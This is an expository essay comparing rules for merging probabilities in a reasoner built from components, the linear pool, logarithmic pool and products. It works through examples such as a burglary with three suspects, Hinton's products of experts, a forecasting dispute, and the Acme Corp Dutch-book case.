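# Averaging or multiplying beliefs: which pooling rule a reasoner built from subagents should use

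## Beliefs, components and the rules for merging them

Opinion pooling combines several sets of probabilities for the same events into one. Statisticians and philosophers have studied it since at least the 1960s, mostly with panels of human experts in mind. It also applies to a single reasoner when it helps to describe that reasoner as a collection of parts, each with its own probabilities, and a rule that combines these into the beliefs the whole acts on. Each part is called a component, and the whole is called a composite. Authors who attribute aims as well as beliefs to the parts call them subagents.

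A person can be a composite in this sense. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe someone considering a mountain hike whose different "selves" disagree about how safe mountaineering is. The hiker has to settle on one opinion before deciding whether to go and what equipment to buy. Some machines are composites more literally. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, describe a 1994 prototype by Ng and Abramson for diagnosing diseases of the lymph system. It held several separate probability models, each encoding one expert's knowledge, and combined their probabilities only at run time, using a weighted average whose weights could vary.

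The obvious way for a composite to merge its components' beliefs is to average them. Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method for spreading belief over rival models, does this. Products of experts, a type of machine-learning system, multiply the components' probabilities instead. The components can also bet against each other in a market, whose prices then serve as the composite's beliefs.

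Most of the literature is about committees, and some of its arguments are weaker when applied to a single reasoner. Dietrich and List hold that averaging is defensible as a fair procedure that gives each member a say, but not as a way of making good use of the members' evidence. Fairness matters little among the parts of one reasoner unless those parts have interests of their own, so for composites the arguments from evidence are the more important ones.

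### Probabilities, odds and evidence

Components can only merge their beliefs over a shared partition, which is a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. For example, heavy rain, light rain and no rain form a partition. Each component assigns these possibilities probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a broader event is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities it covers, so the probability of any rain is the probability of heavy rain plus the probability of light rain.

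A probability can also be written as odds, the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, 0.5 to even odds, and 0.2 to odds of 1 to 4. Odds of *a* to *b* convert back to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Learning comes in through conditional probability. The probability of X given E is

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } E)}{P(E)},$$

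provided that E has a probability above zero. To condition on E is to adopt these conditional probabilities as one's new beliefs after learning that E is true. Bayes' theorem then relates the new odds to the old ones:

$$\frac{P(X \mid E)}{P(\text{not } X \mid E)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(E \mid X)}{P(E \mid \text{not } X)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if X is true than if X is false. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.2, and the barometer falls before 80% of wet days but only 10% of dry ones. A falling barometer then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of two thirds. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* says this arrangement is appealing because it separates a subjective part, the prior odds, from a more or less objective part, the update. For example,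 two forecasters who disagree about how often it rains can still agree on the likelihood ratio of 8.

Evidence can shift probabilities without ruling any possibility out. Dietrich and List represent a piece of evidence by a likelihood function, which assigns to each possibility the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. A reasoner updates by multiplying its probability for each possibility by that possibility's likelihood, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Learning a plain fact is the limiting case, where the likelihood is 1 for every possibility that fits the fact and 0 for the rest.

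### Probabilities as prices

A probability can also be read as a price. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew adopt this reading from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If a ticket pays one dollar when some event happens and nothing otherwise, someone's probability for the event is both the most they would pay for the ticket, in dollars, and the least they would sell it for. Someone who gives a safe hike a probability of 0.9 regards 90 cents as the fair price. This matters even for a reasoner that never bets, because almost any decision under uncertainty involves weighing a sure loss against a possible gain.

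One way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to check whether it allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the bettor's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For example, a badly built composite might take its probability of rain from one component and its probability of no rain from another, and end up with 0.6 for each. It would then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the composite loses 20 cents either way.

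Probabilities that sum to one over a partition protect against that trick, but a Dutch book can also combine bets placed now with bets placed after evidence has come in, exploiting how the composite will revise its prices. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) points out that a group that fails to condition on evidence it might receive is open to a sure loss of this kind, even if each of its members is a perfect Bayesian. A rule for merging beliefs therefore has to produce sensible revisions as well as sensible probabilities on a single occasion.

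### Four rules

There are *n* components, and $P_i(s)$ is the probability that component *i* assigns to entry *s* of the partition. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are nonnegative and sum to one.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

$$P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_i(s).$$

Suppose one of the hiker's selves gives a safe trip a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.70.

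The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled to sum to one:

$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_{i} P_i(s)^{w_i}}{\sum_{t} \prod_{i} P_i(t)^{w_i}},$$

where *t* runs over all the entries of the partition. The rescaling is necessary because geometric averages usually sum to less than one. For the hiker, the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.5 is about 0.671, and that of 0.1 and 0.5, the probabilities of trouble, is about 0.224. Dividing 0.671 by the total of the two gives 0.75. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, note a consequence: a geometric pool is defined only relative to a stated partition, whereas one can average probabilities for a single event without mentioning any other.

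With two possibilities, there is a quicker way to calculate the same number. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) presents logarithmic pooling as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric average of the odds. The hiker's selves have odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the geometric average is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75 again. The rule also has recent uses in AI. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for eliciting and aggregating prior distributions, recommends it over the linear pool.

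The plain product drops the weights and multiplies:

$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_{i} P_i(s)}{\sum_{t} \prod_{i} P_i(t)}.$$

Multiplying odds of 9 to 1 by odds of 1 to 1 gives 9 to 1, so the hiker ends up at 0.90 and the self at 0.5 has no effect. Elkin and Pettigrew place the logarithmic pool and the plain product in one family, since both raise each component's probabilities to some power, multiply the results and rescale. The exponents sum to one in the logarithmic pool but are all one in the plain product.

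How far the rules diverge depends on the numbers that go in. All the pools below use equal weights.

| Rule | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.99 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Plain product | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When both components assign a probability of 0.9, the two averages are also 0.9, but the plain product gives 0.99. Dietrich and List think this increase can be right. If each member of a panel started with a much lower probability and privately found evidence that raised it to 0.9, their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9. If they had all looked at the same data, their agreement would add no evidence, and 0.9 would be the sensible answer.

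The rightmost column shows another difference. As one component moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the linear pool rises by less than five percentage points and the logarithmic pool by about sixteen, so near-certainty affects a geometric average much more. At the extreme, one component can veto a possibility by giving it zero probability, which makes the merged probability zero under the plain product, and under the logarithmic pool too if that component has any weight. Under the linear pool, the merged probability stays above zero as long as one component with positive weight gives the possibility a positive probability. Dietrich and List apply the multiplying rules only to components that give every possibility some positive probability, because otherwise the vetoes might together rule out every possibility.

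The plain product has a flaw that shows up when nobody has learned anything. Let three components start from the same prior of 0.8, odds of 4 to 1, and receive no evidence. Multiplying gives odds of 64 to 1, or about 0.98, a large gain in confidence out of nothing. The trouble is that the prior has gone in three times. Dietrich and List, drawing on earlier work by Dietrich, calibrate the product so that the prior counts once. The result is the prior-corrected product, which divides by the shared prior *p* once for every component beyond the first:

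$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_{i} P_i(s)\,/\,p(s)^{\,n-1}}{\sum_{t} \prod_{i} P_i(t)\,/\,p(t)^{\,n-1}}.$$

This rule requires a prior, and the same two current opinions give the hiker different answers depending on what that prior is. If both selves started at 0.5, the merged probability is 0.90, as with the plain product. If they started at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, even the self now at 0.5 has seen evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nine, and the merged probability is about 0.99. If they started at 0.9, the more confident self has learned nothing and the other has seen evidence that lowered its probability, so the merged probability is 0.5.

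### Two tests

Two properties largely distinguish these rules in the literature. A rule has the marginalization property if ignoring a distinction, such as the one between heavy and light rain, gives the same result before or after merging. A rule commutes with updating, which statisticians call being externally Bayesian, if updating everyone on the same evidence and then merging gives the same result as merging first and then updating the merged belief.

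*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that, with fixed weights, the linear pool commutes with marginalization but not with updating, and the reverse is true of the logarithmic pool. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only formula that commutes with updating.

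Whether the plain product commutes with updating depends on the kind of evidence. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that a multiplying rule commutes with the elimination of possibilities whatever its exponents, and with graded evidence too if the exponents sum to one. The plain product's exponents sum to *n*, so when every component has seen a graded clue, the product counts it *n* times. Elkin and Pettigrew pass every multiplicative rule because their version of the test covers only learning a proposition for certain.

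Russell and colleagues show that, with at least three possibilities, a rule that computes the merged probabilities from the components' current probabilities alone can pass both tests only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies one component.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports an objection from Dennis Lindley, and from Genest and James Zidek, that the merged distribution is not the belief of any individual and so need not behave as an individual's beliefs should. That seems a fair reply to the impossibility result when the merged distribution only summarizes what a panel thinks. It is much weaker for a composite, which has only its merged probabilities to act on and bears the consequences of any inconsistency in them. However, the impossibility concerns rules that use only current probabilities, so a composite with a memory can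 avoid it by also using the prior its components started from, or a record of how well each of them has predicted so far.

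## Rival hypotheses or holders of partial evidence

Whether a composite should average or multiply its components' beliefs depends largely on what the components are. If they are rival hypotheses, each is a complete account of how the world works, and at most one is right. The composite doesn't know which to believe, so it spreads its trust across them and averages. If the components hold partial evidence, each has seen something the others haven't, and all of them may be right about what they have seen. The composite needs to combine this evidence, so it multiplies.

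Averaging follows from the rival-hypotheses reading by ordinary probability theory. Let $H_i$ be the hypothesis that component *i* is right, and suppose exactly one of these hypotheses is true. Then

$$P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(H_i)\, P(s \mid H_i).$$

If a composite would adopt component *i*'s probabilities on learning $H_i$, it can replace $P(s \mid H_i)$ with $P_i(s)$. The result is the linear pool, where the weight $w_i$ is the composite's probability that component *i* is right. If all the components might be wrong, the composite needs one more component to cover that case.

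This is a stronger defence of averaging than Dietrich and List offer, because they consider only people whose opinions rest on evidence, either all shared or all private. They favour the logarithmic pool when the evidence is shared and a product when it is private. The Bayesian argument for multiplying takes more steps and requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the truth.

### Three suspects

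Suppose exactly one of three people, Adams, Baker and Clark, committed a burglary. A detective's mind has two components, and they disagree sharply.

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Component 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Plain product | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

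The linear pool is right if the components are rival theories of the crime. For example, component 1 might be the theory that the burglar had a key, and component 2 the theory that the burglar climbed in through a skylight. Adams had a key and Clark is a climber. Baker's probability is 0.10 under both theories, so it stays at 0.10 however uncertain the detective is about which theory is true.

The plain product is right if component 1 has examined a shoe print and component 2 a voice recording, and both began by treating the suspects as equally likely. The print favours Adams over Baker by 8.9 to 1, but the recording favours Baker over Adams by 10 to 1. Multiplying the components' probabilities gives the three suspects a ratio of 89:100:89. Baker comes out slightly ahead because he is the only suspect whom neither piece of evidence points strongly away from. Dietrich and List think the plain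 product fits only when the components share no background information, so that a uniform prior is plausible. If the detective had good reason to suspect Adams from the start, the prior-corrected product would be the right rule.

If the components are instead (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), multiplying them makes the detective certain that Baker is guilty. That conclusion follows by elimination if the print really does rule out Clark and the recording really does rule out Adams. But if the components are rival theories, it is a serious mistake, because Baker's guilt has a probability of only 0.1 on either theory.

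The logarithmic pool gives nearly the same result as the product here, but it suits two components that have read the same case file and differ only in how they interpret it. It gives each interpretation half weight, so the suspects' probabilities are in the ratio of the square roots of 89, 100 and 89. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, points out that this pool is closer to the true distribution than its components are on average, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that the gain grows with their disagreement. In the burglary, the pool gives every suspect about 3.5 times the geometric average of the components' probabilities, so the detective gains equally whoever turns out to be guilty. The linear pool gives Adams and Clark about 4.8 times that average, but Baker only the average itself. The logarithmic pool can therefore serve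 as a hedge for a composite that doesn't know which reading applies.

The choice of reading can change whom a detective questions. With time for only one suspect, a detective would pick Adams or Clark after averaging, but Baker after multiplying. If Adams then produced a perfect alibi, the averaging detective would give Clark a probability of 0.82, while the multiplying detective would still slightly favor Baker, at 0.53.

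### Products of experts

Hinton's products of experts are machine-learning systems that multiply by design. He contrasts them with mixtures, which are linear pools of models. To sample from a mixture, one picks a single model at random and lets it generate the sample. To sample from a product, one has every expert generate a sample independently and repeats this until all the samples match. This would be hopelessly slow in practice, but it shows that a product needs all its experts to produce the same sample, whereas a mixture needs only one model to produce it.

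So a product can be much sharper than any of its experts, which a mixture can't be. Hinton uses the example of faces, which take about 35 numbers to specify shape, pose, expression and lighting. Each model in a mixture has to be broad enough to cover its share of that space, so the mixture is broad too. In a product, each expert can constrain a few features and leave the rest open. For handwritten digits, one expert might enforce the rough overall shape while others ensure that small patches contain plausible pieces of pen stroke. For sentences, one might enforce agreement between tenses and another the usual order of adjectives.

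The cost comes from the rescaling, which divides by a sum over every possible piece of data *c*. With three suspects this sum, called the normalizing constant, has three terms. For a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels it has $2^{256}$, or roughly $10^{77}$. The constant cancels out when comparing two images under the same product, but training can't avoid it so easily. Let $f_m(d)$ be the probability that expert *m* gives to a piece of data *d*, and $p(d)$ the probability that the whole product gives to it. To make real data more probable, one has to adjust each expert's parameters $\theta_m$ in the direction

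$$\frac{\partial \log f_m(d)}{\partial \theta_m} - \sum_c p(c)\, \frac{\partial \log f_m(c)}{\partial \theta_m}.$$

The first term raises the expert's probability for the real data. The second lowers its probability for whatever the product tends to generate. Estimating this second term requires samples from the whole product, which are slow to draw and vary so much that the estimate is mostly noise.

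Hinton's solution, contrastive divergence, replaces those samples with near copies of the real data. The algorithm takes a real image and samples the state of each expert's hidden variables, the internal quantities the expert uses to explain the image. It then generates a reconstruction from all those states together, and adjusts each expert to make the real image more probable and the reconstruction less so. If the product already models the data well, the reconstruction resembles the real image and the experts change little. The method ignores one term of the exact calculation, but in simulations of 100,000 small networks, Hinton found that an update almost always improved the quantity he was trying to optimize.

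These experts all train on the same data, so they are not quite holders of partial evidence. They divide up the features to be modelled, and training shapes each one to be useful when multiplied with the others, so an expert's probabilities need not be accurate on their own. Hinton describes an expert for English text that gives most strings of words the same low probability, and a higher one to strings in which "shut" comes somewhere before "up". On its own it would be a very poor model of English, since it gives most sentences the same probability as random words. In a product this does no harm, because other experts rule out the random words. More generally, an expert can assign a lot of probability to impossible data as long as the other experts' misplaced probability falls on different data.

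Training the experts separately works less well. Hinton notes that separately trained experts need fractional exponents when multiplied, which brings the rule closer to a logarithmic pool. In his simulations, products that started from separately trained experts were far more likely to get stuck in poor solutions than products whose experts started out vague and were trained together. Exponents of one are appropriate for jointly trained experts because joint training has already set how sharp each one should be given the others. The plain product's success with jointly trained experts is therefore weak evidence for using it on components built separately.

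Products can also assign substantial probability to combinations that nobody has observed. In one demonstration, Hinton fitted 15 experts to clusters of points arranged in a grid with one position empty. Each cluster lay where two elongated experts crossed, and the trained product generated points at the empty position too. This is good generalization if the features combine freely, but a mistake if something rules out the missing combination.

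### A dispute among forecasters

Nobody trains human forecasters to give probabilities that are meant to be multiplied together, so people who pool forecasts have to decide whether to treat the forecasters as rival hypotheses or as holders of partial evidence. In an online forum discussion, Jaime Sevilla recommended using the geometric mean of odds by default. For a yes-or-no question, this is the logarithmic pool. He imagined an outsider who gives some event a probability of 10% and a well-informed insider who gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, and it stays at about 5% if the insider's figure is 0.01% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, so the insider's knowledge has more effect on the result.

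One commenter replied with an example in which a safe option is worth 10 and a risky one is worth 500 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Two experts put *p* at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging their probabilities gives the risky option an expected value of about 25, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 5, which is less than the safe option. If the more pessimistic expert said one in a billion, the geometric mean would favor the safe option even if the prize were 500,000. The commenter thought this was crazy, since the expert who said 10% might be right. The commenter is correct if the experts' estimates are treated as rival hypotheses.

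Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust extreme numbers. Another participant objected that competent forecasters almost never differ by so much unless one of them has seen something decisive or something has gone badly wrong, and that someone willing to bet heavily at a billion to one probably deserves a lot of weight. The commenter answered that scientific experts do report such figures, because they run a model and quote its output without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Sevilla accepted that averaging is right for forecasts that start from mutually exclusive assumptions. He still leaned, without much confidence, towards the geometric mean when each forecaster has already weighed the alternatives.

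The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the opposite default, averaging probabilities. Its main argument is that people often have several models and believe that one is roughly correct, but don't know which. It also disputes the idea that extreme probabilities must come from better information. Suppose one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same probability, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert's figure is less extreme but needs special knowledge to justify it, while the first does not. However, the post concedes that averaging fails when experts have independent evidence, because their agreement can then justify a more extreme probability than any of them gave.

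Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* came up with a pair of cases that I find the clearest illustration of the problem.

Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. The tenth person is obviously confused, but averaging gives about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain. Now suppose they are estimating the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the tenth person has better evidence only in the second, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right.

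Even on the rival-hypotheses reading, a composite should average what the complete accounts imply about the quantity it cares about. Two experts might put the yearly chance of an institution failing at 10% and 0.1%. If one of them is right, the expected lifetime is either 10 years or 1,000, and the average of those is 505. Averaging the yearly chances instead gives about 5%, which seems to imply an expected lifetime of 20 years. But the 5% figure holds only for the first year, because every year the institution survives makes the low-risk account more believable.

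The available data slightly favour Sevilla's default for ordinary forecasting. One participant scored several pooling rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.138 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.116, so the weights mattered more than the rule. The gap between the rules may also have a different explanation, because the geometric mean tends to give more extreme answers, which helps whenever forecasters are too cautious, whatever the source of their disagreement.

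### Telling the readings apart

The most direct test is whether the components could all be right. The burglar can't have got in with the key and through the skylight, but a shoe print and a voice recording can both be genuine. A related test is to let the components share what they have seen. Holders of partial evidence who started from the same prior should then converge on the answer that multiplying was meant to reach. Components that represent rival hypotheses have nothing to share, so they should continue to disagree.

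A component's probabilities outside its specialty also help to distinguish the two cases. A rival hypothesis has to forecast everything, because it is meant to be a complete account. A component that holds one piece of evidence, or enforces one constraint as Hinton's experts do, can treat the other possibilities as equally likely. Multiplying by equal probabilities changes nothing, whereas averaging with them moves the composite closer to equal probabilities.

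With a long enough record, an observer can check how often events happen when the components agree on their probability. Suppose two components start from even odds on each question and both arrive at 0.75. If they hold independent evidence, their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, and such events should happen about 90% of the time. If one of them is right and the other adds nothing, the figure should be 75%. A result near 90% is not conclusive, because two overcautious components looking at the same evidence could also produce it.

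Some components are neither rival hypotheses nor holders of independent evidence. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated several experts who each looked at the same changing process at a random moment. The best policy would have been to copy the expert who looked last, whose information was the most up to date. When the order was unknown, averaging the logarithms of the odds beat averaging the probabilities, since the more extreme forecasts tended to come later. Because these experts fit neither description, a good record for the logarithmic pool doesn't settle which description is true. Other reasoners fit both at once, with rival hypotheses that each combine several pieces of evidence.

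## Updating before or after merging

If a composite's pooling rule doesn't commute with updating, its beliefs depend on whether it merges its subagents' beliefs before or after shared evidence arrives. Genest, McConway and Schervish raise this problem in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* for a panel of experts awaiting the outcome of an experiment.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, collect reasons for wanting a pooling rule to commute with updating, meaning that the group reaches the same opinion whether it updates before or after merging. A group with such a rule looks to outsiders like a single Bayesian. Without one, someone who controls when evidence comes out can shift the group's opinion by choosing the moment, and the group has to work out which order is right. The most serious problem for a composite that acts on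 its merged beliefs is that it can be guaranteed to lose money.

### The Acme case

Russell and colleagues imagine the board of Acme Corp betting on the success of two factories, one making anvils and the other balloons. The board consists of two equal blocs, which can stand for two components with equal weights. The anvil bloc gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3. The balloon bloc reverses these probabilities. Both blocs think the two factories' outcomes are independent. The board cares only about expected money, and for each decision it averages its members' current probabilities. It will learn whether the anvil factory succeeded a year before it learns about the balloon factory.

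A stockbroker offers the board a ticket that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. The anvil bloc assigns a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to only anvils succeeding and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to only balloons succeeding, for a total of 5/9. The balloon bloc also arrives at 5/9, so the average is 5/9. The ticket is therefore worth $37,000 × 5/9, or about $20,600, and the board buys it.

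A year later the anvil factory fails, so the one-winner ticket will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker now offers a hedge, a ticket that costs 18 and pays 37 if balloons fail. The two blocs still put the probability of that at 2/3 and 1/3, which average to 1/2, so the board values the hedge at 18.5 and buys it. It has now paid 38 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 37, so it loses 1 whatever happens to the balloons.

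The board would have done no better if the anvils had succeeded, because the stockbroker would then have offered a hedge that paid if balloons succeeded, at the same price, and the board would have bought it. Russell and colleagues point out that the stockbroker could even announce the whole plan in advance, and the board's policy would still commit it to both purchases.

The hedge is a good buy given what the board believes when it buys it, even though the two tickets together clearly lose money. The board now values the one-winner ticket at 18.5, so keeping that ticket alone means an expected loss of 1.5, and the hedge limits the loss to 1. The board's mistake is lowering the ticket's probability of paying from 5/9 to 1/2. It does this whichever way the anvils turn out, so it could have foreseen the drop a year earlier, when it paid a price based on 5/9.

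Neither bloc would make this mistake on its own. The anvil bloc would buy the one-winner ticket, and if anvils failed, it would buy the hedge and accept a loss of 1. But if anvils succeeded, it would refuse the hedge and keep a ticket it thought had a 2/3 chance of paying. The balloon bloc would hedge only if anvils succeeded. The board hedges in both cases because it averages the blocs' beliefs.

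### Weights that learn

The board can avoid the loss by conditioning the beliefs it had already merged. Its merged probabilities before the anvil result cover four outcomes.

| | Both succeed | Only anvils succeed | Only balloons succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil bloc | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Balloon bloc | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Linear pool | 4/18 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

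When anvils fail, only the two rightmost outcomes remain. The linear pool gives them probabilities in the ratio 5:4, so the probability that balloons fail is 4/9. The hedge is then worth 37 × 4/9, or about 16.4, and the board refuses to pay 18 for it. The one-winner ticket has the same 5/9 chance of paying as when the board bought it.

The board can reach the same answer by changing its weights. The balloon bloc gave the anvil failure a probability of 2/3 and the anvil bloc gave it 1/3. Multiplying the equal weights by these probabilities and rescaling gives the balloon bloc a weight of 2/3 and the anvil bloc 1/3. The weighted average probability of the balloons failing is then 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

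This works in general. Conditioning the linear pool on evidence *E* gives

$$P(s \mid E) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(s \text{ and } E)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(E)} = \sum_i \left[\frac{w_i\, P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(E)}\right] P_i(s \mid E).$$

The right-hand side is a linear pool of the updated components. The bracket contains each component's new weight, which is its old weight multiplied by the probability the component gave to the evidence, then rescaled. Bayesian model averaging uses these learning weights. A composite that applies them after every observation is a single Bayesian whose prior is the weighted mixture of its components' priors, so no sequence of bets like the stockbroker's can guarantee it a loss.

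The formula also shows why fixed weights fail. Fixed weights agree with conditioning if every component with positive weight gave the evidence the same probability, because the bracket then leaves the weights unchanged. They also match conditioning on the question at issue if the components agree about it after learning the evidence. A rule that must handle every possible disagreement can't rely on either condition, so it can keep its weights fixed only by giving all the weight to one component. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Madansky. They also cite a 1968 theorem of Raiffa's, which in effect shows that only learning weights keep a linear pool consistent with conditioning when two components still disagree after the evidence.

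Elkin and Pettigrew think the changing weights favour the linear pool. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. It seems right to trust Daniel more about today's race, since his track record is now better. A rule that commutes with updating while keeping its weights fixed can't give him that extra weight.

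### Why the logarithmic pool commutes

The logarithmic pool doesn't need to change its weights. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the probability of the shared evidence if *s* is true. After updating, component *i* gives *s* the probability $P_i(s)\lambda(s)/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the number that makes its probabilities sum to one. Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool of the updated components is

$$\prod_i \left(\frac{P_i(s)\,\lambda(s)}{Z_i}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{\lambda(s)^{\sum_i w_i}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}} \prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}.$$

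The weights sum to one, so $\lambda(s)$ appears with exponent one. The $Z_i$ don't depend on *s*, so rescaling removes them. This leaves $\lambda(s)\prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}$, the old merged belief updated on the evidence.

With the plain product, $\lambda(s)$ has exponent *n* instead, so it overcounts graded evidence. The prior-corrected product avoids this if the composite also updates the shared prior on the public evidence, because the rule then multiplies by $\lambda(s)$ *n* times and divides by it *n* − 1 times.

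Even when only one component learns a fact, the logarithmic pool gives the same merged belief as if every component had learned it. This is because the component that learned the fact gives zero probability to every possibility the fact rules out and keeps the ratios among the rest. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that this holds as long as every component has positive weight. If only the anvil bloc hears that anvils have failed, the logarithmic pool gives balloons an even chance, just as it would if both blocs had heard. A linear pool with its weights still equal would still give anvils a 1/6 chance of having succeeded.

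For Acme, the logarithmic pool gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, because the two blocs' probabilities in the table have a geometric average of 2/9 for every outcome, and these equal averages are rescaled to sum to 1. The one-winner ticket then has an even chance of paying and is worth only 18.5, so the board refuses it at 20. When anvils fail, balloons still have an even chance, so the board buys the hedge at 18. The hedge alone is an ordinary gamble that either gains 19 or loses 18.

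| Rule | Value of one-winner ticket | Buys it at 20? | Value of hedge | Buys it at 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fixed weights | 20.6 | Yes | 18.5 | Yes |
| Linear pool, learning weights | 20.6 | Yes | 16.4 | No |
| Logarithmic pool | 18.5 | No | 18.5 | Yes |
| Plain product | 18.5 | No | 18.5 | Yes |

The plain product gives the same numbers as the logarithmic pool here because the blocs' opinions are mirror images. The prior-corrected product also gives these numbers if the blocs began by treating the four outcomes as equally likely. Only a reasoner using the linear pool with fixed weights buys both tickets.

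### Overruling a unanimous opinion

The logarithmic pool protects the board from the stockbroker, but it also makes the board turn down the one-winner ticket, which every member would buy. Each member thinks the ticket has a 5/9 chance of paying, with an expected gain of about 0.56.

This extends beyond geometric averages. Russell and colleagues prove that, for two components and at least three possibilities, no rule that uses only current probabilities can simultaneously commute with conditioning, treat the components interchangeably, and always keep a probability that both components share. Their proof is short if the rule must also treat the possibilities alike. Suppose the components' probabilities for three possibilities are (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). Swapping the components has the same effect as swapping the first two possibilities, so the merged belief must give those two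 the same probability. If it also keeps the shared 2/7, it must be (5/14, 5/14, 2/7).

If both components then learn that the first possibility is false, their beliefs over the remaining two become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). These are mirror images again, so merging them has to give (1/2, 1/2). But conditioning the earlier merged belief gives (5/9, 4/9). The logarithmic pool avoids this contradiction by not preserving the shared 2/7. It initially assigns 1/3 to each possibility, so conditioning gives (1/2, 1/2).

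The logarithmic pool preserves some kinds of agreement. If all the components assign the same ratio of probabilities to two entries of the partition, the merged belief keeps that ratio. For example, both Acme blocs think the factories are as likely to both succeed as to both fail, and the merged belief also gives these outcomes equal probability. But the merged belief can differ from the components' shared probability for a broader event, such as "exactly one succeeds", when they reach that total by adding up different numbers.

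Whether the board should mind depends on what the blocs are. If they are rival hypotheses and one of them is right, the ticket has a 5/9 chance of paying under either, so the board should buy it at 20. If they started from even odds on each factory and hold independent evidence, refusing is correct. The anvil bloc's evidence favours anvils by 2 to 1 and the balloon bloc's evidence counts against them by 2 to 1, so the two cancel. The same happens for balloons. Both factories are then back at even odds, which makes the chance of exactly one success 1/2, and the members agreed on 5/9 because they erred in opposite directions.

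Dietrich calls agreement spurious when it rests on conflicting beliefs. In one of his examples, everyone in a group is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, while others think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. This example has the same structure as the one-winner ticket. After merging these people's opinions about the advisers, a composite could reasonably be less confident that Brexit will harm the economy.

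### What current beliefs leave out

Pooling with learning weights seems to do what Russell and colleagues prove impossible, since it commutes with conditioning, keeps every shared probability, and can start with equal weights. For the three possibilities above, a linear pool with equal weights starts at (5/14, 5/14, 2/7). The component that started at (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) gave the evidence a probability of 6/7, and the other gave it 3/7, so their new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The composite then assigns 5/9 and 4/9 to the remaining possibilities, the same probabilities that conditioning the initial pool gives.

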